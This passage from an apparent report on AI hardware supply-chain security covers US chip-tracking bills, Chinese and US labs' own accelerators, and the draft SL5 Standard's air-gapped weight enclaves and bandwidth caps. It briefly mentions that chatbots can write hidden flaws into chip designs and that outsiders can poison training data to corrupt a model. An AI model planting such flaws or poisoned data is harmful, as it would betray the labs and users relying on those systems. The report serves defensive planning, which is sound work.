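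The cloud companies still know about the software, but they can no longer refuse it and remain Nvidia customers. This weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025 between hardware controls and software that customers choose to use. The software only tracks chips, and nothing published about it supports the claim that they can be shut down remotely. Still, a Chinese buyer could reasonably ask what the US government might require next.

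### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Cotton's bill, the Chip Security Act, was close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress still had to pass the whole package.

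| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, including ASML's |

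The Chip Security Act as drafted allows three kinds of check, which are inspections of facilities, declarations by companies, and signals from the chips. Only signals require a tracking function. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's later announcement about cloud companies makes his account more believable.

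Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains when senators first moved to add the three bills to the defence package in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A Chinese company that bought its chips legally has little to fear from a location report alone, since Nvidia already knows which country it shipped them to. The risk is that the company must keep a channel open to an American firm, and the US government could later order that firm to collect more data through it. Britain worried that China could use Huawei in the same way.

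### China's limits on buying Nvidia

Chinese officials had begun steering buyers away from foreign chips before the summons. On July 21, 2025, the Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign hardware might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested that people in the most sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems. It also recommended regular updates, checks of device logs and monitoring for unusual traffic. These measures cost much less than building a new chip industry. An operator can also air-gap its accelerators so that a remote shutdown command couldn't reach them.

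In the weeks around the summons, the authorities sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20. The wording was strongest for government and national security work, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That November, Reuters reported, also from unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel their orders.

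The companies subject to these limits wanted the chips. Just before the summons, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, very likely because it expected Chinese demand.

By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China, although Washington still allowed sales case by case. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from chips less advanced than the H200. Chinese companies have therefore reduced their purchases from Nvidia but not ended them.

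### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei has gained most from Nvidia's retreat. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported in June that Huawei and its smaller competitor Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market. By the end of September, Huawei's Eric Xu was claiming its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), though Huawei acknowledged that figures on Nvidia's share were hard to collect.

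*China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports a projection that Huawei will have roughly 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. Smaller companies are growing too. Biren, a Chinese chip designer, had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of the year, nearly 2,000% more than a year earlier, though this is tiny compared with Nvidia's remaining sales in China.

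Chips can hold a large share of a restricted market without being competitive. Hart puts the Ascend 910C at 60% to 70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, when running language models. It has about one-seventh of the throughput of the much newer B300 in FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. These are rough estimates from a small news site. The FP4 comparison also favours Nvidia, which built the B300 to be especially fast in that format, so the gap in training is probably smaller.

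The Straits Times expected Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, to go on sale in 2027 and still trail Nvidia's best (*Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). Chinese state media reported that one version would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that Huawei planned annual upgrades through 2029 (Ma, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, 2026). Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them into one system. This works for a company with plenty of electricity, but it requires more chips, and China can't easily make more.

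### Manufacturing and memory

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the 910C on a 7 nm process, while TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 4 nm. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. Every extra pass takes time and can introduce defects.

Defects reduce output as well as raising costs. As a hypothetical example, suppose a wafer holds 60 large processors. If 80% of them work, a foundry gets 48,000 good processors from 1,000 wafers. If 30% work, it gets 18,000 from the same number of wafers and machines.

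SMIC also depends on foreign toolmakers for the machines it does have. Chinese factories still buy so much foreign equipment that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the MATCH Act, ASML would need American permission even to service restricted machines there. Even if China made all its own chips, it could lose production if ASML weren't allowed to repair the machines that make them.

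Memory is at least as serious a constraint. No Chinese manufacturer was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume in November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own high-bandwidth memory but hasn't named the manufacturer. Outsiders can't tell whether the memory comes from a Chinese factory that Huawei wants to protect from sanctions or partly from foreign suppliers. In September, CXMT, one of China's two big memory makers, announced mass production of a new generation of memory, but the products it showed were of a type used mainly in phones and laptops.

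The shortage has already raised prices. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reported in September that Chinese manufacturers had increased the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months because global memory makers were charging much more. Foreign suppliers therefore still affect the price Chinese labs pay for domestic chips.

### DeepSeek and Zhipu look at their own designs

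Some Chinese labs want to go further and design their own chips. Around mid-2025, DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, began planning a chip to run its models. It had quietly hired designers, but the project was still at an early stage in July 2026. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, was in early talks with Chinese design companies about a custom processor (Chen, 2026, *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models*).

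The analysts Chen interviewed attributed these plans mainly to cost and the benefits of fitting the chip to the model. They also warned of the huge investment needed before the first chip works. They hardly mentioned security, which makes sense, since a lab that already buys from Huawei gains little protection from Washington by designing its own chip. It would still need a foundry and memory. If it used SMIC, it would compete with Huawei for the same limited production, so the new designs might not increase the country's total supply of chips.

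### What Chinese labs have lost in computing power

The total loss is hard to calculate because smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres don't appear in sales figures, but the performance estimates give an idea of the loss per chip. If Huawei's 910C has 60% to 70% of an H100's performance when running models, a lab would need about 14,000 to 17,000 of them to match 10,000 H100s. To match 10,000 B300s in FP4, it would need about 70,000. It would also have to pay for the additional servers, network equipment and electricity. If the price of each chip rose by 50%, the same budget would buy a third fewer.

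Export controls caused most of this loss, since a Chinese lab can't legally buy a B300 even if its own government would allow it. China added to the loss by discouraging purchases of the H20 and through the rule on state-funded data centres. A private company training commercial models would definitely lose computing power by giving up an available Nvidia chip, in exchange for protection against a backdoor that nobody had shown to exist.

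China now has some protection against a complete cut-off. If Nvidia stopped all sales, Chinese labs could keep buying Huawei's Ascend chips, which they were much less able to do a few years ago. They would still depend on foreign chipmaking machines and probably on some foreign memory. Replacing Nvidia with Huawei removes the danger that Washington will give the supplier orders, but the labs would then depend heavily on a company whose telecom software British inspectors found full of ordinary security flaws.

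### Whether security or export controls drove the change

China's fear of losing supply probably mattered more than its fear of a backdoor, though both played a part. The United States had repeatedly shown that it could cut off supply. It restricted AI chip exports to China from 2022, tightened the limits in 2023, and blocked and then released the H20 within four months in 2025. The Chinese regulator's case that backdoors were a danger relied on proposals and unnamed experts.

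The complaints about the H20 also went well beyond security. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said the chip was neither environmentally friendly nor advanced, as well as unsafe (Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025)). An official who feared only sabotage would have no reason to care how much electricity the chip used. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly argued that selling the H20 could slow Huawei's growth in China, and according to Geopolitechs this sharply increased Chinese scepticism about the chip. For a government that wanted a domestic chip industry, the threat to Huawei could be reason enough to refuse the H20.

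The security concern was at least partly genuine. The strongest warnings applied to government and national security work, where a backdoor would do the most harm, and the American plans for tracking were real. Those plans gave Chinese officials a public reason to reject a chip that many Chinese companies wanted. Relaxing export controls may therefore no longer be enough to bring Chinese buyers back. Within weeks of Washington allowing H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing was telling companies to avoid the chip.

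## Companies that design their own AI chips: Google, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

Chinese labs are turning to domestic chips because they can't freely buy Nvidia's. American companies can buy Nvidia's chips, but several of the largest also design their own. Google has used its TPUs for more than a decade, OpenAI is about to install its first accelerator, and Anthropic is working on one. Apple designs the chips in the servers that support its AI features, and SpaceX and Tesla want to build a chip factory. These are the closest examples of labs owning their hardware, though security is rarely the main reason.

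### What Google can check

Google owns more of its hardware than any other frontier lab. Besides the TPU, it designs its server boards, network equipment and a security chip called Titan, which it installs in servers and peripherals, according to its infrastructure security overview. It also runs its own data centres and keeps some servers in other companies' buildings, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the operator's.

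Titan is a root of trust that lets Google recognise its own machines. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, each chip has a unique pair of cryptographic keys, which it uses to attest to its firmware. Google records the chips' identities in a registry. When a machine requests a certificate, the digital identity that other Google systems will accept, Titan signs the request, and Google can check the signature against the registry before issuing the certificate.

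The keys also depend on the firmware that Titan is running. If Google fixes a flaw in that firmware, it can issue certificates that only patched chips can use, so it doesn't have to take an administrator's word that the update was installed. Google also uses Titan to deliver secrets to a specific machine and to sign important logs so that it can detect later changes. Signing makes it harder for an intruder to rewrite logs that a company still has. F5's intruders apparently waited until old logs had expired, and signing wouldn't have preserved those.

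These checks can expose an impostor machine or firmware that Google hasn't approved, but they can't rule out mistakes in the approved firmware or a flaw that someone planted in it before approval, as intruders did at Juniper.

### What Google still buys

Google relies on other companies for part of the TPU's design and for its manufacture. According to Tom's Hardware, Google owns the architecture and the software, while the American chip company Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can manufacture. Broadcom also supplies power management, packaging and the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed. TSMC then makes the chip. Google also buys many of the other parts on its server boards. It says that it vets the vendors and works with them to audit the security of their components.

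Google also protects customers' data from its own staff. Its Titanium architecture, the security design for its cloud servers, uses confidential computing to limit what administrators can access, and attestation to show that nobody has altered the protected area (Google).

Google's hardware hasn't given it an obvious lead in overall security. The forum post that reviewed labs' public statements ranked OpenAI slightly above Google DeepMind, even though OpenAI owned far less hardware. Such estimates are rough and cover staff access, software and monitoring as well as equipment. But they suggest that owning the server doesn't make up for ordinary weaknesses elsewhere.

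### Why Apple photographs its own servers

Apple runs the larger AI requests from its phones and computers on a service called Private Cloud Compute. The servers use Apple-designed chips with the same kind of security hardware as an iPhone. When Apple introduced the service in June 2024, it published an unusually detailed account of how it protects the servers before they begin operating.

At the factory, Apple inventories the components in each server and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Apple checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. Several Apple teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for keys tied to the server's security hardware only after these checks are complete. A customer's phone sends data only to servers with a valid certificate.

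Apple knows what its chip should contain and chooses who assembles the servers, yet it still plans for someone altering a server during production or delivery. Its procedure also assumes that a single team might make a mistake or be dishonest. Apple could have saved money by trusting its own supply chain, so these precautions are better evidence about the value of ownership than most arguments on either side.

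The images are most useful for detecting an added or substituted component on a circuit board, the kind of implant Bloomberg described at Supermicro. They wouldn't reveal a change inside a chip, so Apple also tries to limit the harm from a compromised server. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides where they came from, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily direct a particular person's requests to it.

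A lab that buys Nvidia servers could copy much of the procedure if the manufacturer gave it reference images and let its staff into the factory. If each server took two hours to photograph and check, a lab that received 10,000 servers a year would need 20,000 hours of work, or about 11 full-time employees. That is a small expense for a frontier lab, and the lab wouldn't have to design anything.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

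OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would jointly develop accelerators and network systems and deploy enough of them to use 10 gigawatts of power. They planned to install the systems in OpenAI's and its partners' buildings from the second half of 2026 until 2029 (Converge Digest). They didn't disclose the financial terms, although Tom's Hardware calls the project a $10 billion programme.

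OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026, and said that engineering samples were already running its models in the laboratory. The chip is for inference (running finished models), so OpenAI still needs other accelerators to train new ones. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with help from Broadcom. Broadcom also provides the network chips, and the contract manufacturer Celestica provides the boards and racks. TSMC makes the processor on its 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

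In August, OpenAI published test results showing its Jalapeño chip ahead of Nvidia's chips and others on several open models. It expected to have only a limited number of systems installed by the end of the year (Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026)). The comparison included Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Nvidia will have replaced by the time OpenAI installs Jalapeño in large numbers.

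OpenAI took nine months to get Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when the designers hand the finished layout to the factory. It believes this is a record for an advanced chip of this type. OpenAI's own models sped up parts of the work. A short schedule leaves less time for security review. Engineers also have to check whatever a model contributes, because researchers at New York University found that chatbots can write hidden flaws into chip designs. Nobody has reported such a flaw in Jalapeño.

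### Anthropic's chip and the talks with MatX

Anthropic's chip programme is at an earlier stage, and most of what is public about it comes from unnamed sources. On July 2, 2026, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported that the two companies were in preliminary talks. Anthropic had not yet decided what the chip would do or how fast it should be, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks with Samsung to manufacture custom AI chip* (2026). By August it was co-designing a chip for inference (Martindale, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, 2026).

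Anthropic also discussed acquiring MatX, a chip startup founded by former Google engineers, for about $7 billion. Reuters reported on August 27 that the two companies were discussing a partnership instead, and it could not find out why the acquisition talks had ended (Outlook Business). Anthropic was also hiring chip specialists from Google and OpenAI and meeting other startups, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic为什么都开始自己造芯片？* (2026), which cites the same Reuters report.

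The most specific description of Anthropic's chip comes from a small Hungarian website and is unconfirmed. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that Broadcom was handling the design and that Samsung would initially make and package about 200,000 chips in South Korea. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* also names Samsung's 2 nm process. Neither gives a cost or an installation date.

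If the reports are right, Anthropic would have some accelerators made without TSMC or a Taiwanese packaging plant. A blockade of Taiwan wouldn't directly stop Samsung's Korean factories, and Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory. South Korea has a hostile neighbour of its own, but a crisis there wouldn't necessarily coincide with one around Taiwan. The choice of foundry would therefore make Anthropic's supply more secure. Anthropic could get much of the same benefit by buying another company's Samsung-made accelerator, if a good one existed.

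The first batch would be small beside Anthropic's other supplies. According to HardverFokusz.hu, each chip would use 1,300 watts, so 200,000 of them would use 260 megawatts. Anthropic's agreement for Google's TPUs covers about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, more than 13 times as much. Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $45 billion over six years for computing at a West Virginia data centre that will use Nvidia's chips, according to 凤凰网. An in-house chip would therefore be one of several sources of computing for some years.

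### The factory that SpaceX and Tesla want to build

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Tesla are the only companies in this section that plan to manufacture their own chips. Elon Musk announced the project, called Terafab, in March 2026, originally planned for Austin (Manufacturing Dive (2026)). A public notice in May put the cost at $55 billion initially and up to $119 billion with later phases. On August 6, Texas's governor announced a site in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, with a first phase of more than $16.8 billion and a state grant of $30 million. Musk promised "logic, memory, and advanced packaging all under one roof" (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026)).

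No foundry customer has attempted anything so ambitious. The budget for the first phase looks low because it is less than the average cost of one of TSMC's Arizona plants, and those don't make memory. Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?* notes that none of Musk's companies has experience in the semiconductor industry, though Tesla designs chips. Terafab was to license its manufacturing process from Intel, and a smaller research factory was to begin making Tesla's AI5 chip in small batches in late 2026 or early 2027 (Peddie, in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*). Musk told investors that this factory, in Austin, would cost around $3 billion and might process a few thousand wafers a month, according to a news story reposted on the chip forum SemiWiki.

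TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said there were no shortcuts and that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production (Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist if the Foundry*). Wei has an interest in discouraging a competitor, but TSMC's first plant in Arizona took more than four years. On Wei's schedule, a factory that SpaceX began in late 2026 would reach full production between 2029 and 2031.

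TSMC may end up in charge of the project. In October it confirmed talks with Terafab about manufacturing but insisted on controlling the factory (Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*). Musk was considering letting TSMC build and run it, according to a DIGITIMES report summarised by Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*. TSMC already has a comparable arrangement in Dresden, where it runs a plant in which Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10%.

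Such a deal would give SpaceX an American factory and perhaps first claim on its output, which would help in a blockade. But TSMC would choose the engineers, run the machines and keep its process secret, so SpaceX would know little more about the integrity of its chips than TSMC's other customers do. Even a company willing to spend tens of billions of dollars may have to give up control of the factory to get a leading process.

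### Who owns which layer

In the table, "owned" means a company does the work itself, "shared" means it divides the work with a partner, and "bought" means it pays another company to do it, including by renting. Apple's row covers Private Cloud Compute as Apple described it at launch, and the rows for OpenAI and Anthropic cover their new chips. The last row covers SpaceX and Tesla before Terafab opens.

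| Company | Chip design | Manufacture | Packaging | Servers | Network | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Shared | Bought | Bought | Shared | Shared | Mostly owned |
| Apple | Owned | Bought | Bought | Shared | Not public | Owned |
| OpenAI | Shared | Bought | Bought | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Anthropic | Shared (reported) | Bought (reported) | Bought (reported) | Not public | Not public | Mostly bought |
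| SpaceX and Tesla | Owned | Bought, own factory planned | Bought, own factory planned | Bought | Bought | Owned |

All five companies pay other firms to manufacture and package their chips. These are the two stages where a cut-off would hurt most and where an outsider would find tampering hardest to detect. The Terafab factory could change this for SpaceX and Tesla, but Musk has told Samsung, TSMC and Micron, "We will buy all of their chips" (Business Chief's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Moves into Chip Manufacturing*), so he evidently sees the factory as an addition to his suppliers.

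### The reasons the companies give

Google began designing the TPU in 2013 to save money on computing. Its engineers later explained that Google would have needed to double its data centres if people had used its voice search for three minutes a day. Google designed the Titan chip for a stated security purpose, to identify its machines and protect their firmware.

Apple is the only one of the five to present its main processor as a security measure. It wanted to extend its phones' privacy protections to its servers, and chose its own chips partly because they already had the necessary features.

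In its announcement of Jalapeño, OpenAI promises faster, more reliable and more affordable AI, and doesn't mention protection against theft or tampering. When OpenAI announced the agreement with Broadcom, its president, Greg Brockman, said that a custom chip would let the company build what it had learned from its models directly into the hardware. Axios reports that OpenAI also wants to depend less on Nvidia. Reports on Anthropic's plans also focus on cost and a wider choice of chips.

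Tesla wrote that it and SpaceX would need "far more chips than current & future global production can supply" (Electrek's *Tesla, SpaceX confirm ‘Terafab’ chip fab site* (2026)). Musk told Wei that Terafab wouldn't exist if TSMC could keep up with his demand. He had also told investors that a domestic factory would protect Tesla against "any geopolitical risks". That is a security motive, but the risk it addresses is losing supply.

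Two of the five companies, Google and Apple, therefore give protection against spying or tampering as a motive, and Google gives it for its security chip, not its accelerator. Product announcements are imperfect evidence of motive, because investors care more about cost and a company may prefer not to advertise its fears. OpenAI, for example, argued in 2024 that future accelerators should keep model weights encrypted until the weights reach the chip, so it has clearly thought about the problem. But if security were the main motive for these programmes, the companies would probably have started with the parts that worry specialists most, such as BMCs and firmware, which cost far less to develop than an accelerator.

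### What a lab gains by designing its own chip

The best-supported benefit of designing its own chips is that a company can add security features without waiting for a supplier. Google made the first Titan chips before the relevant industry standards existed, so it gave them its own method of proving their identity. Nvidia's customers, by contrast, had to wait for the Blackwell generation to use the attestation in Nvidia's fleet-monitoring product.

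A company that designs its own chips also has the design files that an inspector needs, so it doesn't have to ask Nvidia for help. This advantage may be weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic than it seems, because if Broadcom produces the final layout, the lab needs a contract that gives it those files and the right to show them to an inspector.

A lab that designs its own chip may still rely on as many outside companies. A lab that buys an Nvidia server relies on Nvidia, TSMC, a memory maker and a server manufacturer. For its Jalapeño chip, OpenAI relies on Broadcom instead of Nvidia, but it still needs TSMC, a memory maker and a server manufacturer, Celestica. It has also had to share more about its future plans than an ordinary customer would.

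Other labs have made the same replacement. Broadcom works on Google's TPU and on Jalapeño, and reportedly on Anthropic's chip. A spy who infiltrated the right teams at Broadcom might reach the designs of three frontier labs, so Broadcom is a more concentrated target than any one of its customers. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, and Broadcom has long experience keeping rival customers' designs apart. Still, a lab that leaves Nvidia for security reasons should examine Broadcom at least as closely as it did Nvidia.

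### What it loses

Far fewer outsiders will study a lab's private chip than one on general sale, like the Nvidia workstation GPU that the University of Toronto team was able to buy and test. Jalapeño will get somewhat more scrutiny than a purely internal chip, since Microsoft, which has its own security staff, is expected to buy 40% of the output (The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*). But academics and independent hackers probably won't be able to buy one.

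Apple has shown how to recover part of this loss. It publishes the software that runs on its Private Cloud Compute servers, provides tools for examining it, and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. A lab could do the same for its accelerator's firmware without revealing any model weights. It could also use an open root-of-trust design such as Caliptra.

Small production runs are a disadvantage too, because the cost of security work doesn't fall with the number of chips. Suppose a thorough review of a new accelerator and its firmware costs $50 million. That is $250 a chip for Anthropic's reported first batch of 200,000, but perhaps only $10 or $20 a chip for Nvidia, which could spread the cost over several million. Nvidia can also keep a permanent team to attack its own products, whereas a lab with one chip design may have only a few people who understand it well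 enough to try.

Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, says the market for custom accelerators is mainly a few frontier companies working at enormous scale (Furrier, 2026, *The AI factory is becoming the computer*). A lab of that size may save enough on computing to justify a chip programme. If so, it should pay for the security features, the review and the right to inspect the layout from the start, because it can't add circuits after manufacture. A lab that wouldn't save enough to justify a chip programme would get more protection from hiring the 11 people to photograph its servers.

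## Isolation, mixed suppliers and inspection: the SL5 Standard of 2026

A lab that can't own its suppliers can instead assume that some of them will be compromised, and arrange its buildings, networks and purchases so that compromising one component isn't enough to steal a model. The main public plan of this kind is the SL5 Standard, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues for RAND's top security level. The draft reserves in-house development for critical parts that a lab can't buy at an acceptable risk, whereas the former intelligence official quoted by Harris and Harris wanted full control from the mine onwards.

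### The attacker and the deadline

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the standard, began work in March 2025. Its small core team leads about 100 specialists from frontier labs, government and data-centre companies. The standard's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, a deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they may not endorse every requirement.

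The assumed attacker is the strongest on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. These experts would be years ahead of published research and could use access their state had built up over decades. Such an attacker may have an agent inside a supplier before the lab places its first order.

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding they need it. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and staff vetting.

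Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab whose models can almost do AI research by themselves. They expect such a lab to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This matters because no customer could reach a model on the network they propose.

### An isolated network with enclaves for the weights

All work on the protected models takes place on an air-gapped network. The network can include several sites joined by encrypted lines, but it has no connection to the internet or to the lab's ordinary systems. Nobody may be alone in the rooms that house it, which follow the US government's building rules for rooms that handle secret intelligence. They have double-door entrances, shielding against stray radio signals, and no windows or wireless devices.

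This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks for the systems that handle model weights directly. Labs train models, run them and study their internal workings there. An enclave runs only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and try out code inside it, but they can experiment more freely on the wider network. Many labs would have to change their habits a good deal. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

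Isolation makes many implants less useful even if nobody finds them. The beacon in Syria's telephone network worked because the equipment could contact the NSA, which it couldn't have done from behind an air gap. An attacker would need another way to get data out of an isolated network, such as an employee or a portable drive.

The SL5 Standard would make it hard for a lab to train one model at several sites. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly, so staff would carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. Sites that train a model together normally exchange updates far more often than a courier could deliver them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a daily exchange by drive for one type of training, but they call the idea speculative and accept that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rules.

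### Illustration: a terabyte through a one-megabit link

An enclave still has to send out the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves the enclave, so that even a thief who has defeated every other defence can't extract the weights quickly enough for them to be useful.

If the cap were one megabit (a million bits) per second, copying one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The thief would need the whole link throughout, and the lab would probably notice that its own work had stopped.

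The same link can carry roughly 20,000 English words a second, enough to send 1,000 researchers 20 words a second each, faster than people read. Thousands of AI agents exchanging long documents could easily fill it. The lab could save capacity by leaving the model's intermediate reasoning out of the answers it sends, or by moving the systems that need the most data into the enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a number, but RAND proposed two in 2024. The table compares them with the illustration and a fast link between data centres.

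| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second (fast link) | 20 seconds |
| One megabit per second (illustration) | 93 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND, SL5) | 20 months |
| 5% of the size of the weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years |

The SL4 limit applies to network connections, while the SL5 limit covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including drives and paper documents. A lab at SL5 would have to meet both. For a one-terabyte model, the 5% rule limits transfers to about 13,000 bits per second, nearly 80 times slower than the rate in the illustration. RAND said the right percentage needed more research.

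These times assume the thief needs the full-sized model. A compressed copy a quarter of the size would get through the one-megabit link in 23 days, so the lab should base its cap on the smallest version worth stealing. The approach also fails if the lab's legitimate output is nearly as large as the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues say the lab then needs other controls.

Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studied a similar limit as a way to verify treaty compliance. They described a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to the outside, which could answer text questions but not take part efficiently in a larger training run. They thought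 this probably needed only minor changes to existing technology. Thiergart also leads the work on the standard, so this isn't an independent endorsement. Nobody has published results from a frontier lab that works this way.

A cap appeals to a lab that worries about its suppliers chiefly because it works regardless of who made the accelerators. The lab mainly has to trust the device that enforces the cap. RAND recommends that data leaving a protected system pass through very simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. A lab could commission and inspect such a device, or build it itself, for a tiny fraction of the cost of developing an accelerator.

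### Sabotage, keys and ideas

Limiting outbound data doesn't protect against sabotage, because an attacker can damage a model without taking anything out. In Eclypsium's demonstration with Nvidia, changing the weights in place caused the harm. The standard relies on other measures against sabotage, including signed software and firmware checks. It also treats training data as part of the supply chain, because outsiders can plant material in it that corrupts a model. Owning a chip factory wouldn't help with this problem. The lab would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening had cleared it, and people would review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

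The link's one-megabit speed limit doesn't protect encryption keys, because they are so small. A typical 256-bit key would cross the link in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a thief who also had one of the encrypted drives could then read the weights. The standard therefore keeps the accelerator's keys in a part of the chip that the rest of the server can't read, and recommends that two people approve operations involving the keys that protect the models. RAND adds that there should be no way to recover a lost key, because someone could abuse the recovery procedure.

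Research ideas are even harder to contain. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival with enough chips could use those ideas to train its own model without stealing any weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method. Against the most capable states, this could mean isolated facilities and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, which many researchers would dislike.

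### Illustration: two suppliers, each with a 5% chance of compromise

Data travelling between sites on the protected network would pass through two encryption devices in a row, each made by a different company. The NSA has a similar "Rule of Two" for protecting classified information with commercial products. Both devices need a certificate under a US government standard. A certificate alone is weak protection, as Juniper's customers discovered, but an eavesdropper would have to defeat both devices to read the traffic.

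If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of being compromised, and the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

A shared part can eliminate this benefit. If the entire 5% risk comes from a chip that both suppliers buy from the same company, both devices fail together 5% of the time, and the second adds no protection. Even if the shared chip has only a 1% chance of compromise and each device's total risk is still 5%, both fail together about 1.2% of the time, more than four times as often as they would with no shared part.

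The standard counts two suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryptors. This test is too loose by itself, because the two devices could still share a chip or firmware, and the companies could even have the same hidden owner. A lab should ask both makers for a list of the main chips and software in their devices, and for proof of who owns the company.

The calculation applies only to secrecy. An attacker who only wants to stop the traffic can do so by disabling either device, and the chance that at least one supplier is compromised is 9.75%, almost twice the risk with a single supplier. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to provide backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

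Mixing accelerators has a similar drawback. If a lab runs the same model on Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, both handle the weights, so a thief needs to compromise only one. With the same invented figures, the lab's risk of theft would rise from 5% to 9.75%. A second type of accelerator still helps if one company stops delivering, although TSMC makes both. A lab could get that benefit with less risk by keeping its most valuable model on the hardware it has examined most thoroughly and running less sensitive work on the other.

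### Supplier lists and inspection

Thiergart and colleagues ask labs to keep an inventory of their direct suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are, and to assess those suppliers continuously. Labs would buy from lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. Contracts would pass the security requirements down to subcontractors, and the lab would look into suppliers up to four or five steps away. It would also screen suppliers' staff with access to critical designs.

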